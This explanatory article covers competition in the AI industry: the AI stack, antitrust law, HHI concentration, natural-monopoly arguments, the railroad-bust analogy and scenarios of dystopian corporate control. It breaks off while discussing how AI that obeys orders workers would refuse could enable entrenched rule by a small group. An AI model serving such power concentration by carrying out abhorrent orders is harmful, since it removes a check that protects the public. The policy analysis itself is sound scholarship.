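# Calls to prevent an AI monopoly and the fear of a dystopia under corporate control

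## AI companies, market power and competition law

General-purpose AI models, which economists often call foundation models, can be used for many different tasks. The best known are those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies build the most capable ones, called frontier models, and they buy chips and rent computing from an even smaller group. Since 2023 economists, lawyers and campaigners have urged governments to step in before a few companies control the technology, and some warn that corporate control could lead to a dystopia. Their opponents reply that AI is fiercely competitive, that early intervention would do harm, or that the leading companies need room to co-operate on safety. Much of the argument depends on how the AI industry is structured and what competition law already allows governments to do.

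### The AI stack

The AI stack is the chain of inputs and products that runs from chip-making equipment through chips, cloud computing and models to applications. A firm is upstream of the firms it supplies with inputs, and those firms are downstream of it.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC of Taiwan uses them to manufacture chips that other companies design. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a working AI accelerator. The fast memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators, and its rivals include AMD and Broadcom. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the supply chain further back, to electricity and to minerals such as gallium, which comes almost entirely from China.

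Cloud companies buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. The largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud; Crusoe and IREN are smaller specialists. Their main customers are model developers, which in late 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Some of these developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. Many developers share such models on the platform Hugging Face. Some downstream applications belong to model developers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others come from companies that build on someone else's model. IBM, for example, puts OpenAI's models into the platform it uses for consulting clients.

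The layers are easier to describe than the companies, because the largest companies operate at several layers at once. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. Google had the most links, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The search started from 36 model developers and could not see private deals, so it probably overstates how central those companies are. The overlap of roles is plain enough without it:

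| Company | Chips | Cloud | Own models | Stakes in other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Own designs | Google Cloud | Gemini | 13.4% of Anthropic |
| Amazon | Own designs | Amazon Web Services | Nova | 14.6% of Anthropic, about 5% of OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Own designs | Azure | MAI | 27% of OpenAI, some Anthropic shares |
| Nvidia | Main supplier of accelerators | Minor | Nemotron | Some Anthropic shares |

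The Anthropic figures come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, and date from the company's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a special class of stock. The commercial ties may matter more than the shares. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each of which keeps a fee. Amazon and Google rent computing capacity to Anthropic, resell its models and own shares in it, while also selling competing models to the same customers.

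Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* valued Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI at $135 billion, and the Polish technology site CentrumXP reported the same figures from Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2026. That report also showed $24.1 billion of revenue from commercial agreements with OpenAI, which has promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The evidence for Amazon's stake is weaker, because Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* is a secondhand account of a Financial Times report of July 2026. In deals like these, the money invested can return to the investor as payment for chips or computing. Cen and colleagues note that this circular spending may be part of a healthy, self-sustaining industry or may inflate the apparent value of every company involved.

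### Market power, vertical integration and foreclosure

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing enough customers to make the change unprofitable. A model developer has little market power if its business customers can switch to a rival by changing a few lines of code, because it would lose their business if it doubled its price. It has more when customers have built their products around its model and would need months of rework to switch, since many of them would pay the higher price.

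A monopoly is a market with one seller. ASML, for example, is the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Lawyers also use the word for a firm so dominant that its remaining rivals hardly restrain it. An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers that watch each other's prices, such as the three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

Vertical integration means that one company operates at several levels of the stack, as Google does with chips, cloud, models and search, and it can lower prices. If an AI service costs nothing to produce and demand is 100 minus its price, a single integrated monopolist earns most by charging 50 and selling 50 units. If a cloud monopolist instead sells computing to a separate application monopolist, the cloud company's best price is 50. The application company adds its own margin and charges 75, and sales fall to 25 units. Customers pay more, and the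 two companies together earn less than the integrated one. Economists call this double marginalisation, and it is a standard reason for allowing vertical mergers.

Another danger is foreclosure, the use of control over a needed input or sales channel to shut out rivals. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes an example from Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, in which a dominant cloud provider favours its own AI products through better prices, earlier access to computing or bundling. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its listing documents, saying that its cloud suppliers may put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors in which they have invested.

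Whether a supplier would do this depends on what it stands to gain. Withholding chips from Anthropic would help Google's Gemini, but Google would also lose resale fees and reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic, worth about $147 billion at the listing price. Owning a stake in a rival can weaken a company's incentive to exclude that rival, but it can also weaken the incentive to compete hard against it, which is a separate concern.

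Control of an input can matter even if the input is cheap. In Akimitsu's model, the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in the input's price multiplied by the input's share of total cost, at least for small changes. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price raises the chip's cost by 0.01%. But if suppliers refuse to sell gallium, a manufacturer with no stock and no substitute cannot make the chip. China began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States the following year.

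### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists and authorities commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. It is near 0 when many tiny firms share the market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. Squaring gives large firms more weight. In a hypothetical market where four companies rent out AI computing, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by 3,000 gives 3.3, so the market is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal firms. If the two smallest companies merge, their combined 30% share contributes 900 instead of 500, and the index rises to 3,400.

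The U.S. Department of Justice considers a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The 2023 merger guidelines lowered this threshold from 2,500. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that, under those guidelines, federal agencies presume a merger of competitors is illegal if it leaves the market above that threshold and raises the index by more than 100 points. The hypothetical merger meets both conditions, though the companies could still rebut the presumption in court.

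The index depends on where the authority draws the boundary of the market. If the four companies persuade a judge to count the many tiny organisations that run AI on their own machines, and these account for half of all use, each company's share halves and the index drops from 3,000 to about 750. A high figure also doesn't prove market power, since a firm may have grown large by being better or cheaper. By Akimitsu's measure, frontier-model use and cloud computing were below 1,800 in July 2026, while several steps in chip-making were far above it.

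### What competition law forbids

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts how firms obtain market power and what they do with it. Being a monopoly is not in itself illegal in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom.

The main US rules are in two old statutes. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between two or more parties that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing between rivals without examining its effects, and they judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason." The price-fixing rule would apply to two AI developers who agreed on what to charge for their models. Section 1 also covers agreements meant to serve the public, so a pact between developers to delay risky models could end up in court.

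Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, even by a company acting alone. Under the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. A developer that won every customer because its model was better would be within the law, and could charge a high price. The same developer would risk a lawsuit if it kept its position through contracts that barred cloud companies from offering rival models. Section 2 also covers attempts to monopolise, but the plaintiff must show a dangerous probability that the attempt would succeed.

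Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers and acquisitions, including purchases of part of a company's stock, that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" lets the authorities challenge a deal based on its predicted effects. The law exempts shares that a buyer holds purely as an investment and does not use to reduce competition. This exemption is easier to claim for non-voting shares like those Amazon and Google hold. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these laws alongside the states and private plaintiffs, and judges decide contested cases.

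EU law has a counterpart to each of these rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and Article 102 bans abuse of a dominant position. Dominance is lawful, but European courts hold that dominant firms have a special responsibility not to distort competition. Article 102 is broader than section 2 because charging unfairly high prices can be an abuse.

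Under EU merger control, companies must notify the European Commission of large deals and wait for clearance. The usual tests are based on turnover and require at least two of the firms to each exceed €250 million within the EU, a threshold that young AI companies often do not reach. Nvidia has agreed to pay almost $13 billion for Hugging Face, which, Bologa points out, has annual revenue of only $150 million. American officials are already making inquiries about the deal.

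The EU added a different kind of rule in 2022 with the Digital Markets Act, which applies to gatekeepers, companies that others must go through to reach customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for a single service. Gatekeepers must follow a fixed list of duties, such as not ranking their own products above those of rivals, and the Commission does not have to prove that a breach harmed competition. In September 2023, it named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as the first six gatekeepers. When it became law, the Act covered services including search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but did not list AI models separately.

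The United Kingdom chose a more tailored system. Since January 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to give a large company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if an investigation finds that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA then writes conduct rules for that company alone. It designated Google in search and search advertising in October 2025. The designation, which appears in Cen and colleagues' data, also covers Google's AI-written search answers, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

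These rules differ in when they apply. Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 apply after the event, when an authority or a plaintiff argues that a company's past conduct broke the law. Merger control can stop a deal before it does any damage. The Digital Markets Act and the British regime also set duties in advance, but only for companies that are already large or entrenched. All these laws therefore do little to restrain a developer that grows quickly without buying other companies or excluding competitors, until it is very big. People who call for pre-emptive intervention, meaning action before a firm is dominant or harm has been proved, are mostly asking for powers that competition authorities do not have or seldom use.

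### The consumer welfare standard and the New Brandeis school

People disagree about what competition law is for. In the middle of the twentieth century, American courts were suspicious of size itself. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court blocked a merger that would have given the combined company about five percent of the market. Scholars associated with the University of Chicago objected that such decisions harmed the public by punishing efficient firms and protecting inefficient ones. Robert Bork, a Yale law professor, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that Congress's only aim in the Sherman Act was consumer welfare, and that a practice should be legal if it neither raised prices nor restricted output. Judges largely adopted this consumer welfare standard over the following decades. Its defenders value it because it gives courts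 a question they can answer with evidence, and many now consider quality and innovation as well as price.

The New Brandeis school is named after Louis Brandeis, an early twentieth-century Supreme Court justice who thought concentrated private wealth threatened self-government. Lina Khan revived the argument in a 2017 article about Amazon. She argued that a platform with patient investors can keep prices low for years while it takes over a market and then the infrastructure its rivals depend on, and that a test based mainly on short-term prices will detect this too late. She also objected to companies competing in marketplaces they run, because they can study their rivals' sales and use the knowledge against them. Khan later chaired the FTC, from 2021 to 2025. Critics answer that protecting competition for its own sake keeps weak producers in business, and some mocked the movement as "hipster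 antitrust".

The lower HHI threshold in the 2023 merger guidelines came out of this movement. The Congressional Research Service considered it uncertain whether judges would follow the guidelines, because some lower courts had read the Clayton Act as concerned mainly with economic welfare, while the guidelines gave weight to market structure in its own right.

If Slater's cloud provider bundles its own model with its computing and the bundle is cheaper, a follower of Bork sees a benefit to customers and will want evidence that rivals are likely to leave the market and prices to rise afterwards. A New Brandeisian would already object to one company both supplying its competitors and competing with them. Lichtenberg reports that Khan, who opened an FTC inquiry into the cloud companies' AI investments while she was chair, said in November 2026 that their stakes in Anthropic create "the deep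 kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. An economist who accepts the consumer welfare standard can still support early action if she expects a future monopolist to raise the price of AI and thinks the courts would take too long to undo the damage.

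## The case for acting before a monopoly forms

The most detailed economic argument for early action is that the costs of AI development could lead to a monopoly even if no one breaks the law. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that frontier models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. Vipra was then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia. When they wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival. They later revised the argument substantially because that lead did not last.

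### Why the frontier might have room for only one firm

A developer pays most of the cost of a new model before selling anything. Training requires computing power, data and highly paid staff, and it costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Answering one more question costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as use grows, which economists call economies of scale. A newcomer with few customers has to spread the same training cost over far fewer sales.

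General-purpose models also have economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can plan a holiday and check computer code. Adapting it for a hospital or a shoe factory costs much less than training another from scratch, and the customer often already has the specialised data. A company that trained a model only for hospitals would compete with a firm that had already recovered most of its costs in other markets.

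Early entrants also benefit from securing scarce inputs first. Websites that once allowed software to collect their text for training now block it. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of a 2024 version of the research, reported that 79% of major US news sites blocked OpenAI's collector. Companies that own search engines, email services or social networks can use their own data instead. Engineers who can build frontier models take years to train, and they prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a newcomer must usually pay them extra to leave a market leader. Chips are also scarce, and large buyers can reserve them in advance.

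Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few firms to set prices at the top of the AI market, but predicted fierce competition among companies content to stay a year or two behind. Those companies can use older chips and smaller models, and can choose from many more engineers. A Google engineer's memo, leaked in May 2023, had argued that even the leaders had no lasting protection, because small open models could learn by copying the answers of large ones. Vipra and Korinek replied that such copies did well on everyday questions but lacked the range of the originals. That was a fair reply to the copying argument, but several openly published models overtook the original GPT-4 within about a year.

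### What a second developer costs

A simple cost function shows why the argument leads to a single firm, and also where it is weaker than it looks. Let the yearly cost of supplying q units of AI output be

C(q) = F + cq

where F is the cost of training the model and c is the cost of running it for one more unit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that F is $12 billion, c is $1, and customers want 12 billion units a year. One firm can supply them all for $24 billion, or $2 a unit. If two firms each train a model and serve half the customers, each spends $12 billion on training and $6 billion on running it. Together they spend $36 billion, or $3 a unit. The second firm adds exactly F to the total, because society has paid for the same thing twice. With n firms the waste is (n − 1)F.

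A monopoly can have lower costs than competing firms and still charge customers more. A single firm with costs of $2 might charge $5, while two competing firms with costs of $3 might charge little more than $3. Vipra and Korinek similarly note in a footnote that a single producer would avoid duplicated training but gain a great deal of market power.

The example so far covers one year and one model. In practice a frontier model is out of date within months, and its developer has to pay for another. Over five years, with the same illustrative numbers, the totals are:

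| | One firm | Two firms | Extra cost of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train once, then only run the model | $72 billion | $84 billion | $12 billion (17%) |
| Train a new model every year | $120 billion | $180 billion | $60 billion (50%) |

Repeated training makes duplication more wasteful, which strengthens the efficiency argument for a single firm, but it also makes that firm easier to challenge. If training happens only once, the established firm has already spent its $12 billion and can cut its price almost to $1 without losing money on further sales. A newcomer needs to charge $2 in its first year even if it wins every customer, so it doesn't enter. If everyone must train again next year, the established firm needs to charge $2 as well, and a rival with enough money can compete on equal terms. The market is then closer to what economists call a contestable market, where rivals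 can enter and even a dominant firm must therefore behave as if it had competitors.

That holds only if last year's winner keeps no advantage from its existing model. Suppose that model does some of the research and cuts the company's next training bill from $12 billion to $9 billion. The company now breaks even at $1.75 a unit, while the newcomer still needs $2. Loyal users, reserved chips and experienced staff would also help the winner. The dispute over natural monopoly is therefore largely about how much of an advantage survives from one generation of models to the next, which cannot be determined from the simple cost function.

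The running cost also matters. If c were $5 instead of $1, one firm would spend $72 billion a year and two would spend $84 billion, so the second firm would add 17% to the total instead of 50%. The duplicated spending would still be $12 billion, but a buyer would hardly notice it beside the cost of running the models.

Actual training costs have grown so quickly that the original figures are out of date. Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4. The revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), put the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million, while the Economic Policy summary, written only months earlier, had given $650 million for Gemini. Both numbers came from the research group Epoch, so even careful outside estimates could be very uncertain. The 2024 paper also reported that spending on computing for frontier models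 had been growing about threefold a year. At that pace, a training run that cost $130 million in 2023 would cost almost $4 billion in 2026, though this is only an extrapolation.

Today's contracts are far larger. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon alone come to roughly $30 billion a year if it spreads the payments evenly from late 2026. This is good evidence that a frontier developer now needs enormous sums, but because the money pays for running models as well as training them, it doesn't show how F compares with c.

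### A price war that might not last

By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra were describing a very different market. Sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular public ranking, in which people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The top two models, from OpenAI and Google, were 37 points apart. Under the ranking's formula, a model with a lead of D points has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) chance of winning a comparison, which is about 55% for a 37-point lead. With the models this close, customers could treat the leading ones as near substitutes.

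Prices reflected the competition among developers. In less than 20 months OpenAI had cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92%, and many observers thought that developers were barely covering their running costs. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete at the frontier. If competition stayed that fierce, they wrote, there would be little reason to worry.

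They worried that it would not. Developers that sell at running cost never recover the fixed cost F, so investors must be expecting profits later. Many digital platforms had similarly lost money for years before a shake-out, in which one or a few survivors took the market and raised their returns. A market that shifts quickly towards one firm in this way has "tipped".

The number of firms that can survive depends on how quickly costs grow compared with sales. Suppose customers in the illustrative market pay $4 a unit. After the running cost of $1 a unit, $36 billion a year is left for training, enough for three developers at $12 billion each. If training costs triple to $36 billion each and sales stay the same, only one developer can cover its costs. If sales triple as well, there is still room for three. In practice, the price would not stay fixed, and harder competition would leave room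 for fewer. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether training costs or expected profits would rise faster, so their revised position is better described as a warning about a possible monopoly than a forecast of one.

They also compared the forces that tipped platform markets toward a dominant firm with those in AI. A social network gets better for each user as others join, while a ChatGPT user gains little from having other people on ChatGPT. Conversations with users supply some training data, but they are not the main source of improvement, and the advantage fades if each extra batch of data improves the model less than the last. Habit matters more, because people who are used to one assistant may not bother to try a better one.

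Korinek and Vipra describe an intelligence feedback loop that has no close parallel among platforms. The developer with the best internal model uses it to write code and do research, finishes the next model sooner, and pulls further ahead. In 2024 they could point to Google's statement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, which makes the mechanism much less speculative. It could still fail to produce a monopoly, because each advance may be harder than the last and rivals have capable models of their own.

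Three years after the first paper, no developer dominates the market. Several still compete at the frontier, and Akimitsu's July 2026 figure for frontier-model use was below the level American authorities treat as highly concentrated. This is strong evidence against the idea, prompted by OpenAI's lead, that an early lead is enough to secure the market. It is weaker evidence against tipping, since platform markets also looked competitive before their shake-outs. *Economic Policy* published the final version of Korinek and Vipra in 2025. In *Neural Network Effects*, a short account for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek still urged policymakers to act swiftly to avoid a winner-take-all outcome. The premise remains in dispute, and *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) rejects it outright.

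### Why advocates don't want to wait

Supporters of early action think it is a mistake to wait and see whether an AI monopoly forms, because they expect one to be much harder to remove than to prevent. Their reasons involve the market, the courts and politics.

An early lead in the market can create habits and contracts that outlast it. Vipra and Korinek noted that developers were giving away chatbots or selling access cheaply, and that businesses were being built around those prices. It was unclear how easily those businesses could switch providers if prices later rose. If a rival went bankrupt in the meantime, a court ruling in its favour would not by itself revive it.

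Acquisitions are also hard to reverse. By the time an authority has unwound one, the buyer has seen the trade secrets and the staff have moved. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of the start-up Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept, as did Google with Character.ai. All three deals gave an already large company more talent. Korinek and Vipra suspected that the smaller companies agreed to them because they believed they could not compete alone as training costs rose. If so, the deals were an early, modest consolidation of the industry.

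Courts are slow by comparison. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed. A judge found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and he ruled on remedies in September 2025. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, who once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, called for a forward-looking competition policy for AI in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (Wheeler and Baer, 2025). In *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026), they argued that slow, after-the-fact enforcement cannot keep pace with technology markets.

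Complaints that regulators act too late predate the AI boom. In 2019 the Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms, a group of academics convened at the University of Chicago, criticised authorities for doing too little while today's internet giants were growing. Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist and former Justice Department official, chaired its work on market structure and has since modelled the monopoly pricing of AI with Susan Athey. Even rules meant to work in advance can be slow. Korinek and Vipra pointed out that a company normally has to meet the thresholds of the EU's Digital Markets Act for three years before it counts as a gatekeeper, more than twice as long as xAI took to reach the frontier. The Act lets the European Commission designate a company that it expects to become entrenched soon, but only after an investigation, and the company then has fewer duties than other gatekeepers.

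Supporters of early action also argue that a monopolist would use its profits to gain political influence and keep its position. Regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator or the law to its own advantage, becomes more tempting as more money is at stake. Vipra and Korinek cited an example from before any monopoly existed, when Google, Microsoft and others lobbied the EU to place the duties in its AI law on companies that use general-purpose models instead of those that make them. The Economic Policy summary describes a future in which one or two providers control a significant part of the economy. Officials might depend on such a company's models for their own work, and could hardly threaten to shut it down.

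The same concern counts against some early rules. Large companies can pay lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones can, so extensive requirements may protect the firms they were meant to restrain. Vipra and Korinek acknowledged this when the heads of Google and OpenAI asked for regulation in 2023. They also warned in 2024 that authorities embarrassed by their record on platforms might regulate AI as if it posed the same problems. The argument for acting early therefore supports measures that keep the market open to new firms much more than it supports early regulation in general.

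### Different reasons for the same urgency

People who want early action often disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, argued for early action in a WIRED article published during the Biden administration, before ChatGPT appeared. It compared the companies' early moves to the opening of a chess game and said that antitrust action in technology often comes too late. It proposed that officials work through several possible futures, including a dystopia of "algorithmic poverty", in which people supply data without pay and the resulting systems take over their paid jobs. The group presented this scenario as a planning exercise and did not estimate its probability.

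The article reported that a handful of companies accounted for two of every three dollars spent on AI worldwide. The five largest employers of American AI specialists had a median of about 18,000, compared with roughly 2,500 for the next nineteen. Google had bought 30 AI start-ups. The big technology companies already looked dominant by these measures, but the article did not mention OpenAI or Anthropic, which went on to lead the market. Anyone who had acted on the article by restraining only the obvious big companies would have missed the ones that mattered most a few years later. However, both newcomers needed the big companies' money and computers to get there.

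Gail Slater, whose example of a self-favouring cloud provider appeared earlier, sees the danger in that dependence. This version of the argument holds even without a natural monopoly in models, because ten equally capable developers could still depend on two or three cloud companies. Wheeler made a similar case in a January 2026 speech that appears in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). He said that the firms that became Big Tech through computing power, data and distribution were using the same resources to become "Big AI". A month earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), he had warned that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing.

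Campaign groups put more of the blame on the companies. In the chapter *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose: How Tech Companies Have Rigged the AI Market*, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, describes much of the demand for AI as fear of missing out. It says businesses are forcing the technology into their work because they believe every competitive company must have an AI strategy. The Open Markets Institute, a Washington anti-monopoly campaign group, has focused on the risk that governments will rescue the largest companies if the boom ends badly.

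Korinek and AI Now explain concentration differently, and the purpose of early action depends on the explanation. If training costs make one developer cheaper than two, breaking up the leader means paying for the same research twice, and officials may prefer to supervise the leader as they would an electricity company. If the leaders owe their position to bundling, exclusive contracts and acquisitions, stopping those practices could leave several healthy competitors. Both explanations can be true at different layers of the AI stack. Vipra and Korinek allowed for this by treating the economics of training and companies' strategic behaviour as separate causes of concentration.

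Others care most about political power. Project Syndicate's *Preventing Big AI* quotes the law professor Eric Posner, who called a future of unprecedented economic concentration and corporate political power "all but inevitable". Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, fears a return to the tainted democracy of America's Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century period of great industrial fortunes. Posner's claim is stronger than anything in Korinek and Vipra's revised paper. It also fits oddly with a call for prevention, since trying to prevent something nearly certain to happen would be of little use.

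The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, offers a more cautious reason to act. Its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) observes that forecasts of higher productivity assume broad access to powerful and affordable AI. That access depends largely on whether new companies can enter the market and customers can switch at low cost. Someone who accepts this has a reason to keep the market open even if a monopoly is unlikely, because the expected gains are large and depend partly on affordable access.

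### An AI bust and the railroad comparison

Most versions of the argument assume that AI keeps growing, but Tom Wheeler warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (November 2026) that a railroad-style crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first.

In the cost example, three developers could cover their training bills when sales left $36 billion a year after running costs. If a crash halved that to $18 billion, only one could. Developers that rely on outside investors would run out of money before those owned by companies with profitable search, advertising or cloud businesses, and would have to sell when few buyers had cash.

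American merger law has an exception that makes the scenario more plausible. Companies may defend an otherwise illegal merger by showing that the target is about to fail, cannot reorganise in bankruptcy, and has looked in good faith for a buyer that would harm competition less. Courts seldom accept this defence. In a general crash, though, a struggling developer might search in good faith and find no buyer except a giant, and officials would face pressure to approve the deal so that employees and customers did not lose everything. Deciding in advance which companies may buy which others would be easier to defend than deciding during a panic.

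Railroads are a real precedent, but they consolidated more slowly than the warning might suggest. The United States completed its first transcontinental railroad in 1869, and investors poured money into more lines. In 1873 the bank of Jay Cooke, who was financing one of them, collapsed. More than a hundred railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026). By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. But some of the best-known combinations came only after another panic, in 1893. J.P. Morgan formed the Southern Railway from bankrupt lines in 1894, and Edward Harriman took over the Union Pacific a few years later. This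 history supports the claim that busts help large owners buy up weak ones, but it gives no reason to expect a single crash to consolidate an industry quickly.

Railroads and AI companies also raise money differently. The railroads borrowed heavily, whereas Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were paying for much of the AI boom out of profits, which reassured investors until recently (Fortune, 2026). Relying on profits makes a crash less likely to ruin everyone at once, but it makes Wheeler's outcome more likely if a crash does come, because the profitable companies would be left to buy the rest. Investors' confidence has been weakening, however. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that the industry was relying more and more on complex and opaque financial instruments. If the largest companies have borrowed too much themselves, they may be unable to buy the others.

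Many railroad customers also had fewer choices than AI customers do now. A farmer beside a single track had one way to get grain to market. *For tech giants, a cautionary tale from 19th century railroads*, an article in The Conversation by a historian of the period, describes how railroads without real competitors on many routes charged different customers different rates. AI models reach customers over the internet, so a business in Iowa can buy from any developer that sells in the United States. If two of five developers merged, that business would still have four to choose from. On this point the comparison exaggerates the danger, at least while several good models remain and switching is affordable.

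Kshirsagar thinks that in other respects the railroad comparison understates the danger. Track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, so society kept the benefit after investors lost their money. He gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years, so a newcomer could not buy a bankrupt company's computers cheaply and use them to compete. Only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have enough steady income to keep replacing their chips. A railroad also seldom knew which farms were most profitable and could not easily run one, whereas a cloud company can see which AI applications attract heavy use and launch its own.

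Kshirsagar's estimate of chip life is at the short end. The big cloud companies have generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts, and older chips can still run smaller models. Short-lived chips would make a failed rival less attractive to buy, although the buyer might still want its engineers, customers and electricity contracts. Kshirsagar also mentions open-weight models as an asset that could survive a crash. They do not wear out, and anyone who had downloaded one could keep using it after its developer went bankrupt. This would preserve competition among less advanced models more reliably than at the frontier, where somebody would still have to pay to train the next generation.

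The railroad story may best support the case for acting early by showing how long regulation can take. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, fourteen years after Cooke's bank failed, and by Kshirsagar's account its limits on the railroads did not take effect for nearly two more decades. Wheeler wants regulators to have their rules ready before a crash. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by Sherer of the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse the largest companies a rescue. West considers a bailout arguably under way already. If the government rescued the giants while smaller developers failed, public money would help produce the concentration that Wheeler fears, even if no company bought a rival.

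## How corporate control of AI could lead to a dystopian future

Critics who warn of a dystopia under corporate control of AI have at least three futures in mind, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Most people would not call it a dystopia if a company that dominated AI only overcharged its customers, even for years.

The mildest dystopia is an economy that depends on one or two AI suppliers. If most hospitals, banks and tax offices ran on the same model, a faulty update or the supplier's bankruptcy could stop them all on the same day, without anyone intending harm. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that buying from several developers may not help if they share a cloud company or chip supplier.

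In a dystopian future, a few companies decide how people work, what they read and what they can buy, and the people affected cannot challenge those decisions. Suppose scheduling software gives a warehouse worker a low score. Her employer can't explain the score, the developer refuses to, and every other warehouse in the region uses the same software. She can still vote and go to court, but neither is likely to help her much.

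The most extreme future is lasting rule by a small group, which researchers call extreme power concentration. Under Stead and Hobbs's definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, AI must enable a few actors to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The world is a long way from that. According to *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, which focuses on global problems, no company's revenue equals even 1% of world output. Walmart has the largest revenue, at about 0.6%, and even that overstates its share because revenue includes the cost of the goods it resells.

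Today's AI could be enough to create dependence on a few suppliers, but rule by a few probably requires much more capable systems. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the article and works at the research group Forethought, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. She would then expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but within the historical range.

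### How dominance could become political control

The argument that a dominant AI company could end up with political control usually starts from the dependence of employers and governments on workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Amazon needs about 1.5 million people to run, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Anyone planning something that most people find abhorrent has to persuade many of them to help. AI that could do most jobs would remove this limit, because its owner could run more copies instead of hiring, and the copies might obey orders that people would refuse. Workers who were no longer needed would also have little bargaining power, whatever monopoly pricing does to wages.

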